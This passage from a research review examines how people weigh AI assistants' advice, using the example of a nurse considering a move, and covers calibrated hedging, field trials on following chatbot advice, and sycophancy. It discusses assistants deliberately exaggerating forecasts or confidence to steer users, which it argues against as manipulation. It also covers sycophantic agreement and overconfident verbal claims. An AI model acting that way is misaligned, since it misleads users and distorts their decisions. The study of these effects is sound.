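An AI assistant may be able to acknowledge uncertainty without losing influence, depending on how it does so. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) argues that people dislike advisers who sound unsure of themselves, rather than uncertain advice itself. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after getting advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who acknowledged uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that, as an exception, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident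 adviser added "probably".

Stating uncertainty precisely may even increase an adviser's influence. In all but one of the studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were more likely to prefer an adviser's numerical forecast to their own when the adviser's forecast included a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results are slightly at odds with those of Price and Stone, whose moderate adviser also gave numerical probabilities, yet people preferred the extreme one. People may not mind probabilities as such, but take one near 50% as a sign of ignorance when a rival offers 90% for the same stock. If so, an assistant risks little trust by telling the nurse "between five and twelve months", but risks more if the nurse is comparing that answer with another assistant's "eight months, definitely".

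### How a language model's wording changes reliance

People judging a model's answer usually have only its wording to go on. The model's internal probability for its chosen answer, relative to the alternatives, is a more direct measure of its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability with how likely people thought the answer was to be right. Their 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, on questions that the models got right 50% to 63% of the time.

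When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The researchers then had the models open each explanation with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the internal probability, people's confidence came closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

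The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. The first phrase lowers an adviser's standing, but it also makes people less likely to follow a mistake, so an assistant should use it when it is unsure of a claim and omit it otherwise.

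Villavicencio and colleagues tested different places to show uncertainty in an answer. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from a small OpenAI model that were right half the time. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, some saw uncertain words shaded red, and the rest saw no sign of uncertainty. The shaded words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and people who saw scores for each step checked the web less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People seem to have treated the scores as if someone had already checked the answers for them.

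A model's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Among those who saw no explanation, average confidence was 5.88 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

This matters more because models' wording doesn't reliably reflect how likely they are to be right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models often use phrases expressing certainty or doubt, but that these phrases don't reliably track the models' underlying certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the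 same answer appeared in the user's message. Confidence expressed in words rose by an average of 26.8%, and calibration got worse. Asking a model to assess its answer as though the user had written it gives a more trustworthy estimate.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research that found models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user's wording was anxious. A frightened nurse would therefore be less likely than a calm one to hear how uncertain the forecast was.

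### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether seeing an AI's answer changes people's willingness to decline a question when they aren't sure. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose details that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline any question. Some could see the model's answer before giving their own, and the others worked alone.

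In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. When nothing depended on being right, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people working alone. They must have given up some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

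In one experiment, people using AI were much surer of themselves than people working alone. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people using AI. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

In that experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. People with AI were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the questions, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people working alone lost about 1 cent. Paying for accuracy made participants consult the AI a little less and raised their accuracy. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI declined 8%, still far below the 41% among people working alone.

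Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice could not have been sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. That seems too strong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and someone whose assistant is usually right has some reason to trust it on a new question. The experiments show how much harm a fluent wrong answer can do, but not how unreasonable it was to trust one. Nobody has tested whether usually correct advice would reduce how often people decline to answer by the same amount. Several leading models often answered most of these questions correctly.

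Unlike in the usual set-up, participants gave no first estimate, and many probably had no opinion about the turtle to defend. This may explain why the results also look like the opposite of egocentric discounting. People may cling to a view they have already formed but accept almost anything they are told when they have none.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) appears to conflict with Marcoccia and colleagues' finding on confidence. Participants who had asked for or received AI advice ended up less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. The two findings can both be true, because Marcoccia and colleagues asked how sure people were of each answer, and many of those answers had come from the AI. People could therefore trust an answer more while trusting their own judgement less.

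Answering film trivia is very different from making a decision about a parent. But "I don't know yet" is a useful answer for the nurse because it leaves time to visit the city or talk to the parent. If a fluent recommendation makes that option less attractive, it could hurry the decision without mentioning urgency.

### The case for overstating, and what is wrong with it

Since people tend to discount good advice, an assistant might exaggerate so that they end up in the right place. The figures that follow are simple arithmetic and not the results of an experiment. The nurse's first estimate is 3 months and the honest forecast is 8. If the two are equally accurate, the best final estimate is 5.5. A nurse who gives the advice a weight of 0.37, the average for a neutral adviser, gets only as far as 4.85. To bring that nurse to 5.5, the assistant would have to say:

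3 + 2.5 / 0.37 ≈ 9.8 months

This works for a user with exactly that weight. The table shows where others would end up.

| Weight the user gives | Estimate after hearing 8 | Estimate after hearing 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.37 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Exaggeration doesn't help people who ignore advice, and it does the most damage to people who defer completely. In the earlier group of a hundred people, 50 ignore the advice, 40 meet it halfway and 10 adopt it. Saying 9.8 instead of 8 raises their average estimate from 4.5 to 5.0, closer to the best estimate of 5.5. But the average squared distance from 5.5 rises from 3.8 to 5.3, so people's individual estimates are less accurate overall. The best single figure to give this group would be 6.75, an understatement.

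The argument is stronger if the assistant is much more accurate than the nurse. With a best weight of 0.8, the target becomes 7 months and the best single figure for the same hundred people is 9, a modest exaggeration. But the exaggeration reduces the average squared distance only from 9.0 to 8.8, because half of them still aren't listening.

The assistant also needs to know each user's own initial forecast, which people often don't mention when they ask for one. If another nurse expected a search of 12 months, the honest forecast of 8 would lower the nurse's estimate to 10.5, close to the best figure of 10. A forecast of 9.8 would lower it only to 11.2. To help this nurse, the assistant would have to exaggerate in the other direction, forecasting below 8 months.

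An assistant could instead keep the forecast honest and exaggerate only its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides the best evidence that this can help. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The researchers modelled how earlier participants had responded to advice and used the model to choose how far to inflate the stated confidence, without changing which answer the advice favoured. People who saw the inflated confidence generally improved more than those who saw the original. In a follow-up with British participants, their gain in accuracy was 5.2 percentage points larger.

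The advice in that follow-up was right almost 90% of the time, on tasks where earlier participants were right only 64% and 71% of the time on their own, so pushing people towards it was bound to improve their decisions. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports the opposite result. Overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice, underconfident AI led them to ignore right advice, and both made the final decisions worse. In the nurse's case, inflated confidence does further harm. Someone who defers would end up with the honest figure of 8 months, but would have no reason to save for a search that might take 12.

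Exaggeration can also fail because the listener is suspicious. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) studied a game in which a well-meaning adviser recommends one of three actions to someone who can't tell whether the adviser is well-meaning. The listener starts out inclined towards action 1, will accept a recommendation of action 2, and rejects action 3 because it is what a biased adviser would recommend. When action 3 is best, the adviser does the most good by understating the case and recommending action 2. Most advisers in the experiment didn't distort at all, and 63% recommended the best action in every case in the first round.

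The honesty objection applies to distortion in either direction. The nurse asked what the assistant expects, and "9.8 months" is a false answer even if it leaves the nurse with a better estimate. It also fails the rough test for manipulation, because a nurse who learned that the assistant had added almost two months to allow for stubbornness would subtract them, and might wonder what else it had adjusted. A defender of exaggeration could reply that the nurse is better off not knowing, but the assistant could get much of the same benefit openly by saying "eight months" and adding that people tend to move too little towards forecasts like this one.

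Listeners would also learn to correct for exaggeration. If users discover that the assistant stretches the distance between their view and its own by 35%, as the figure of 9.8 requires, they will shrink it again and end up back at 4.85. An honest assistant would have even less influence if users mistook it for an exaggerating one. They would read its 8 as 6.7, and a user who gave that a weight of 0.37 would end up at 4.4. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time, and say that their method is not yet suitable for practical use. A single nurse might never catch the exaggeration, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users repeats it to all of them, and one person who recorded and compared its answers would be enough to expose it.

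### Calibrated force in the nurse's case

The alternative is for the assistant to press each claim as hard as its evidence allows. One reply can then be firm in one sentence and tentative in the next. With invented figures, it might read:

"I've just checked today's listings, so I'm confident that they include about forty posts at your grade. Most are night shifts. It's harder to predict how long you'll need to find a day post, but my best estimate is eight months, with about a 70% chance of between five and twelve. You have savings for four months, so I'd strongly advise against resigning before you have an offer. Whether to move at all is a much closer call. I lean towards it if evenings with your parent matter more to you than seniority, but you know that far better than I do."

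The forecast justifies the strong advice. If the remaining 30% divides evenly between shorter and longer searches, the nurse has only a 15% chance of finding a post within five months, and a smaller chance of finding one before the savings run out. Few people have values that would make that a good bet. Softening the warning to sound modest would also be miscalibrated, and it could cost the nurse several months' rent.

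The assistant should recommend the move less forcefully, even though each claim behind the recommendation is fairly solid on its own. Suppose the move turns out well only if the nurse finds a day post within a year, which has an 85% chance, and the parent stays well enough to enjoy the evenings, which the assistant puts at 60%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.85 × 0.6, or 51%. Saying "so you should go" in the same assured tone as the listings would present roughly even odds as an established finding. Whether a 51% chance is good enough also depends on how much the nurse values those evenings, so no percentage could express how sure the assistant should be that moving is right.

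Villavicencio and colleagues found that people did less outside checking when they saw a score for every step, which is a drawback of stating confidence separately. A few plain words where the confidence changes may work better than a number on each sentence, though nobody seems to have compared the two for personal decisions. The assistant could also link to the listings and suggest ringing one of the hospitals. These would test the eight-month forecast better than anything else it could say.

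## How far people act on an assistant's advice

Most of the experiments so far ended when the participant gave a final answer, whereas the nurse would still have to resign, rent a flat and leave. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether people act on an assistant's advice, and their results look contradictory. In one large trial, three quarters of people said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice. In another experiment, people rated a chatbot's advice highly but then behaved much like people who had received none.

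### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before today's assistants existed, psychologists disagreed about whether people shun or favour advice from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes in its forecasts were less willing to stake their earnings on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had also seen that the model was more accurate. They coined the term "algorithm aversion" for this reluctance. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

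The results conflict less than their names suggest, because the aversion appeared mainly after people had seen the algorithm err. Other experiments found no preference between algorithmic and human advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) cite work on all sides and see growing evidence that people use advice from machines about as much as advice from humans.

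The algorithms in the older experiments typically gave a numerical answer to a question the researchers had chosen. An assistant will discuss almost anything, give its reasons, answer objections and suggest a next step. Users also reveal a lot about what they hope to hear, so the assistant's advice can shift in that direction during the conversation. A statistical forecast of hospital vacancies would not change because the nurse sounded keen to move. The nurse may also never get clear proof that the assistant was wrong, so the kind of experience that produced aversion in 2015 may be rare in personal decisions.

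### The UK trial

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is the most direct test of whether people act on an assistant's personal advice. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered sixteen questions meant to steer them towards a particular problem. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing the problem with GPT-4o, under every combination of three settings: the model's instructions on safe practice, its instructions to give concrete advice, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, a control, chatted with the same model about a hobby or interest.

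All participants knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had. The control group chatted about hobbies, but GPT-4o offers suggestions even in those chats, and 59.5% of the group said they had followed them.

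Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to give concrete advice or to be careful made no reliable difference to that share. This is weak evidence that such instructions never matter, because both changed the number of suggestions only slightly.

Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. The share who reported following it was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the two analyses must have counted different people or different advice. People were also more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which suggests that at least some of them were not just carrying out existing plans.

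People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately severe, but even 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe said they had done what the model suggested. Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. They found no reliable link between these grades and whether people followed the advice, and conclude that users do not rely on AI less when the stakes are higher.

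The data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. The estimate suggested that people follow high-stakes advice less often, but the range of plausible values (−0.17 to 0.01) only just included zero. Luettgau and colleagues say that most participants raised relatively low-stakes issues, so few conversations can have been about decisions like leaving a permanent job and moving to another city.

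### What the 75.6% can mean

The control group's rate gives some idea of how far to trust these reports. Some people who ignored the advice may have said they followed it, out of politeness or because they remembered wrongly. Let t be the share who really followed it, and f the share of the others who wrongly said yes. If nobody denied following advice that they did follow, then:

reported share = t + (1 − t)f

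The false-report rate, f, would be highest if nobody in the control group followed any of the suggestions, in which case it would equal their reported rate of 59.5%. The true share in the advice groups would then be (0.756 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595), or about 40%. So if both groups misreported at the same rate, between 40% and 76% of people in the advice groups did something GPT-4o had suggested. Even 40% would be a lot of people for a single 20-minute conversation.

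The rates of misreporting may have differed, however. Someone who has told researchers about a failing relationship may feel more pressure to report progress than someone who has told them about knitting. A yes can also mean a large action or a small one. After conversations about leaving a job, a person who had resigned and a person who had updated a CV could both say they had followed the advice.

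A larger difficulty is that people can follow advice without being influenced by it. Suppose someone already meant to see a doctor about a painful knee, and GPT-4o told them to see one. They would truthfully say they had followed the advice. To find out how often this happened, the researchers would have needed a group who described a personal problem, received no advice and later reported what they had done about it. The control group also received advice from GPT-4o, but about hobbies, so it can't serve this purpose. The 16-point gap between the groups therefore shows that people report acting more often on suggestions about their problems than on suggestions about their hobbies, but it doesn't show how many people acted because of the model's advice.

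Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of algorithm aversion, and they contrast the high rate at which people followed the advice with older findings that people resist advice. But the trial had no human adviser, so it could not show whether people would have followed a person more. The 75.6% figure is also not comparable with the average weight of 39% from experiments on estimates, because it is a share of people.

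### Following advice and feeling better

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer detectable. Personal details again helped a little, since people whose model had them were better off at the follow-up than people whose model did not, though no better off than the hobby group.

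People who said they had followed the advice gained more than people who said they had not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that some people were more willing to make changes, and would have acted and felt better whatever the model said. About 6–8% of people in each group crossed the screening threshold for depression or anxiety between the two sessions, with no sign that personal advice made this more or less common. The trial used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and less than 1% of participants would have seen one without it.

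Given these results, the high rate at which people followed the advice isn't evidence that it helped. But the results don't show that the advice was bad either, because two to three weeks is too short to judge most decisions about careers or relationships, and good decisions can make people feel worse at first. Three weeks after deciding to move, the nurse would probably still be working out a notice period and worrying about rent.

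### Convincing advice that changed nothing

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured what people did with money instead of relying on self-report. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

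People who talked to the model rated their adviser about 0.9 standard deviations higher for being trustworthy and convincing than people who talked to a human did, and the gap was slightly larger for being rational. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. It more often gave facts about the charity, stated its own preference and explained its recommendations.

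People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 64% of the people who had talked to a human believed that they had, but the donation result was the same among those who believed it.

The experiment did not rule out a modest effect. The reported statistics imply that talking to the model could have lowered the average donation by as much as about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or raised it by as much as about £1. Averages can also hide individual changes, and a few people raised or lowered their donation by more than £50 after talking to an adviser.

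The transcripts suggest why the advice had so little effect. The model affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Outright challenges were very rare, occurring in 0% of the model's conversations and 3% of the humans'. (Agreeable advice can do harm whether or not it changes a donation.) The model suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations, averaging £36.70, and human advisers did so in a third of theirs, averaging £35.90.

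When the researchers put the same decision to the model without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whether they asked it to decide or to advise. Its suggestions resembled those of ordinary people only when it was talking to them. Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's answers to isolated questions may be a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation. Asking the assistant whether people in general should move closer to ageing parents could therefore give the wrong idea of what it would tell the nurse.

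### Moral advice with and without reasons

The experiment by Krügel and colleagues found far more influence, even though participants read only one short answer. In May 2023, participants read about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone pushed a stranger off a bridge into its path. They then read an answer on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and made their own judgement. ChatGPT had written the answers in December 2022, some recommending the sacrifice and others opposing it. The researchers deleted the argument for half the participants and left only the recommendation. They also told half that the advice came from a "moral advisor" rather than ChatGPT.

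The table gives the share of people in each group who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Named adviser | Recommendation | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Do not push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Do not push | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation changed the share by between 43 and 59 points, while the reasons made no reliable difference. It also didn't matter whether people thought a machine had written the advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, use any advice as a way out, and find justifications afterwards. Participants' ratings of the advice are consistent with this. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had read the reasons found it more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6), even though the reasons had not persuaded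 any more people to follow it.

This fits poorly with Yaniv's view that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it, but it doesn't show that people ignore reasons altogether. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Landes and colleagues (2026) found that few people adopted moral advice when an AI justified it badly. People may assume that advice given without reasons has good ones behind it, but reject advice when they read the reasons and find them poor.

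The size of the effect is probably specific to the set-up. The judgement was hypothetical and had no consequences for participants, the task took about five minutes, and participants did not state a view before reading the advice. The researchers also analysed only the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the recommendation, which would tend to exclude people who had given the advice little attention. Current users would also be unlikely to get such an answer, because by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice.

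### Spending, investing and taxes

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, investments that track a whole market. One fund was strictly better, so choosing the other was a mistake whatever the investor's preferences. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that a bank had provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to persuade participants also influenced their choices, but significantly less.

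These chatbots were meant to promote a particular fund. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied an assistant with no product to promote. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026, randomly assigning them to four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and the last did neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended that they cut back.

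The conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But people remained about as uncertain as before, and their explanations of inflation and grasp of economics changed little. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. Someone who expects prices to rise could reasonably buy a car now, pay off a mortgage or save more, but may do nothing because the options are confusing. The assistant seems to have influenced people by narrowing those options.

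An experiment that measured only beliefs could easily miss this kind of influence. The nurse might finish a conversation with the same expectations about the job search and the same feelings about the parent, but with a list of three hospitals to ring on Monday. That is good for the nurse only if ringing hospitals is the right next step, and the nurse may be no better able to judge that than before.

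*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave some homeowners access to a chatbot about appealing their property tax. Access raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Only 78% of those with access started a conversation, so the increase among those who did was probably closer to 12 percentage points than 9. Some may have used the chatbot instead of hiring an agent, so these figures do not show how many appeals were new. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households.

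*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked people's conversations with an assistant on an American wealth management platform to their later trades. After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. This reduced the return they lost to poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified. Portfolios improved on average, although Baldinger had considered that a flattering assistant might simply endorse whatever investors already held.

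Baldinger's evidence comes from recorded trades, so it doesn't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did. Its weakness is that investors chose when to start using the assistant. Baldinger compared changes among people who adopted it at different times, which removes any lasting differences between early and late users. This comparison can't fully rule out that people turned to the assistant just when they had decided to reorganise their savings.

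The direction in which an assistant's advice moves people depends on the model. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on South Korean pension choices, found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o, although both are OpenAI models. Two savers who trusted their assistants equally could therefore end up with quite different pensions if they used different versions.

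### Repeated and personalised conversations

Most of these studies involved one conversation. In practice, people return to the same assistant, which may retain what they told it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand.

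Repeated contact affected how competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. The two kinds of personalisation had different effects on how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Talking to the model could also change how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people.

Every participant talked to a model, so changes over the five days might partly come from getting used to the study and its questionnaires. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a session, and those people may have liked the conversations less. The model introduced an assigned topic each day, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, so the study is better evidence about attitudes toward an adviser than about what people do when they face a decision of their own.

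Its results fit the small effect of personalisation that Luettgau and colleagues found. Akbulut and colleagues also describe work on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which tailoring arguments to the reader made less difference than the model's size, its training and the rhetorical strategy it used. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that their 4-point effect is a lower bound, because a commercial assistant may have months of a user's conversations, while their model had a few questionnaires. That is plausible, but a five-day study can't show whether it is true.

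### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured influence. Suppose 100 nurses consult an assistant about whether to move. Sixty lean towards moving and 40 towards staying, and the assistant supports each nurse's leaning. If they all follow its advice, a follow-up survey will show that 100% did so. But if 60 of 100 similar nurses who consulted nobody also move, comparing the two groups will show no effect. Luettgau and colleagues used the first kind of measure and Maier and colleagues used the second, so the same behaviour could have produced both results.

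The effect of advice on a decision therefore depends on how far the advice is from what the person would have done anyway. If a person plans to give £30 of the £97 and gives advice a weight of 0.4, a suggestion of £37 would raise the donation by £2.80, too little for the donation experiment to detect reliably. A suggestion of £97, which GPT-5.5 chose outside a conversation, would raise it by £26.80. People often give less weight to advice far from their own view, so the real increase might be smaller, but it would still be easy to detect. Maier and colleagues' result is thus weak evidence that people resist an assistant's influence, because the assistant hardly tried to influence them.

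The other experiments fit this pattern. Greubel and colleagues tested chatbots that promoted one fund regardless of what the person was inclined to choose, and these chatbots had large effects. In Baldinger's data, the investors whose holdings were furthest from standard financial advice improved the most.

An adviser's influence also depends on whether the person already has a view. Maier and colleagues had people state a preference before they talked to an adviser, and that preference strongly predicted what they finally gave. The participants in the trolley experiment stated no preference beforehand, and many had probably never thought about the question, like the people in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz. If so, the nurse would be hardest to influence on whether to move, after months of thinking about it, and easiest to influence on questions that had never come up, such as whether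 to ask for a career break.

Differences in stakes explain the results less well. The largest effect came from a hypothetical trolley problem and one of the smallest from a task with a chance to win real money, as we would expect if people were more careful when something depended on the answer. But homeowners and investors changed their behaviour with their own money at risk. Their decisions depended heavily on facts, though, and an investor can reverse the decision by selling an index fund a month later. Luettgau and colleagues' trial is the main evidence on serious personal problems, and it relies on participants' own reports of what they did.

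Length of contact doesn't explain the results on its own either. A few lines of text changed judgements about the trolley, and five minutes of contact affected household spending, but conversations of about four minutes had no detectable effect on donations. Longer contact may matter more because it gives an assistant repeated chances to advise on the same decision. Over several weeks, the nurse could ask about a job advert, a worrying phone call from the parent and a draft resignation letter. Together, the replies could have a large effect even if none was very persuasive alone.

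An assistant that always agreed with the nurse could also affect what the nurse does. Someone who has leaned towards moving for two years without acting on it is in much the position that Gorodnichenko and Heil describe. The donation experiment would not have detected this kind of influence, because everyone in it had to enter an amount within a few minutes. The nurse can put the decision off indefinitely, and a reply that said "yes, go" and set out the first three steps could lead the nurse to resign by the end of the week.

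## Influence by agreeing with the user

An assistant that says "yes, go" to a nurse who already wants to go may change how sure the nurse is and how much longer the nurse thinks about the decision, even though the nurse's preference stays the same. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. Sycophancy is easy to overlook as a form of influence because people end up doing what they were already inclined to do.

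### How agreement changes a decision

Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 60% chance that moving is right, meaning that they would be glad of it in two years. The nurse tells the assistant that they are leaning towards moving. Over several evenings, the assistant praises the nurse's devotion, repeats the nurse's own reasons in better prose, and never raises a difficulty. The nurse ends up 90% sure without having learned anything new.

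The nurse prefers moving whether 60% or 90% confident that it is right, but may act differently at the two levels. Suppose a trial month in the city would cost £2,000 and show for certain whether moving was right, while a mistaken move would cost £10,000. At 60% confidence, the nurse expects to lose £4,000 by skipping the trial, so the trial is worth paying for. At 90%, the expected loss is only £1,000, so the trial no longer seems worth the price. Since the evidence still supports only 60%, skipping the trial leaves the nurse £2,000 worse off on average.

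A weight-of-advice score would miss the influence of agreement. The score is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate, and when the two are close, people often keep their estimate and score zero. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found in six experiments that advice could raise people's confidence even when they gave it no weight, and that it raised confidence more the closer it was to their own view. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that agreement from a high-quality adviser hardly changed people's best guesses but made people significantly more confident. People are usually overconfident already, so agreement can make their calibration worse.

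### When agreement is evidence

Sometimes the extra confidence is justified. A rise from 60% to 90% multiplies the odds by six, from 3:2 to 9:1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the nurse should become that much more confident if an adviser who says "go" is six times as likely to say it when moving is right as when it is wrong. An assistant that says "go" to everybody who leans towards going is equally likely to say it in either case, so its agreement should leave the nurse at 60%.

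Adding true facts doesn't solve the problem if the assistant picks them to suit the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who has some initial evidence, d₀, and tells an assistant one of the hypotheses it supports. The assistant replies with an example, d₁, that is typical of what the user would see if that hypothesis were true. The user takes it for a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might mention and the examples they might get, the new belief in any hypothesis h equals the old one:

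average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Suppose a hundred nurses have the same evidence about whether to move, and 60 tell the assistant they think they should move while 40 say they should stay. If the assistant keeps giving each nurse examples that support their view, the 60 become almost certain they should move and the 40 almost certain they should stay. Their average belief in moving is still 60%, so as a group they are no closer to the truth, though each feels much better informed. This can happen even if none of them is vain or biased, as long as they assume the assistant would have given anyone the same examples.

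Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In puzzles like this, many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". GPT-5.1 then gave participants two more sequences that followed the true rule, and they revised their guess and their confidence each time.

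| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

By default, the model had much the same effect as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. The experiment used a number puzzle, which is very different from a decision about a parent, and nobody had a stake in the answer. But the experiment does show that an assistant can make people more confident in a wrong answer by giving them only true examples.

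### Agreement about quarrels

When a personal decision involves a conflict, agreeing with the user can also harm somebody else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. GPT-4o sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + rejecting replies)

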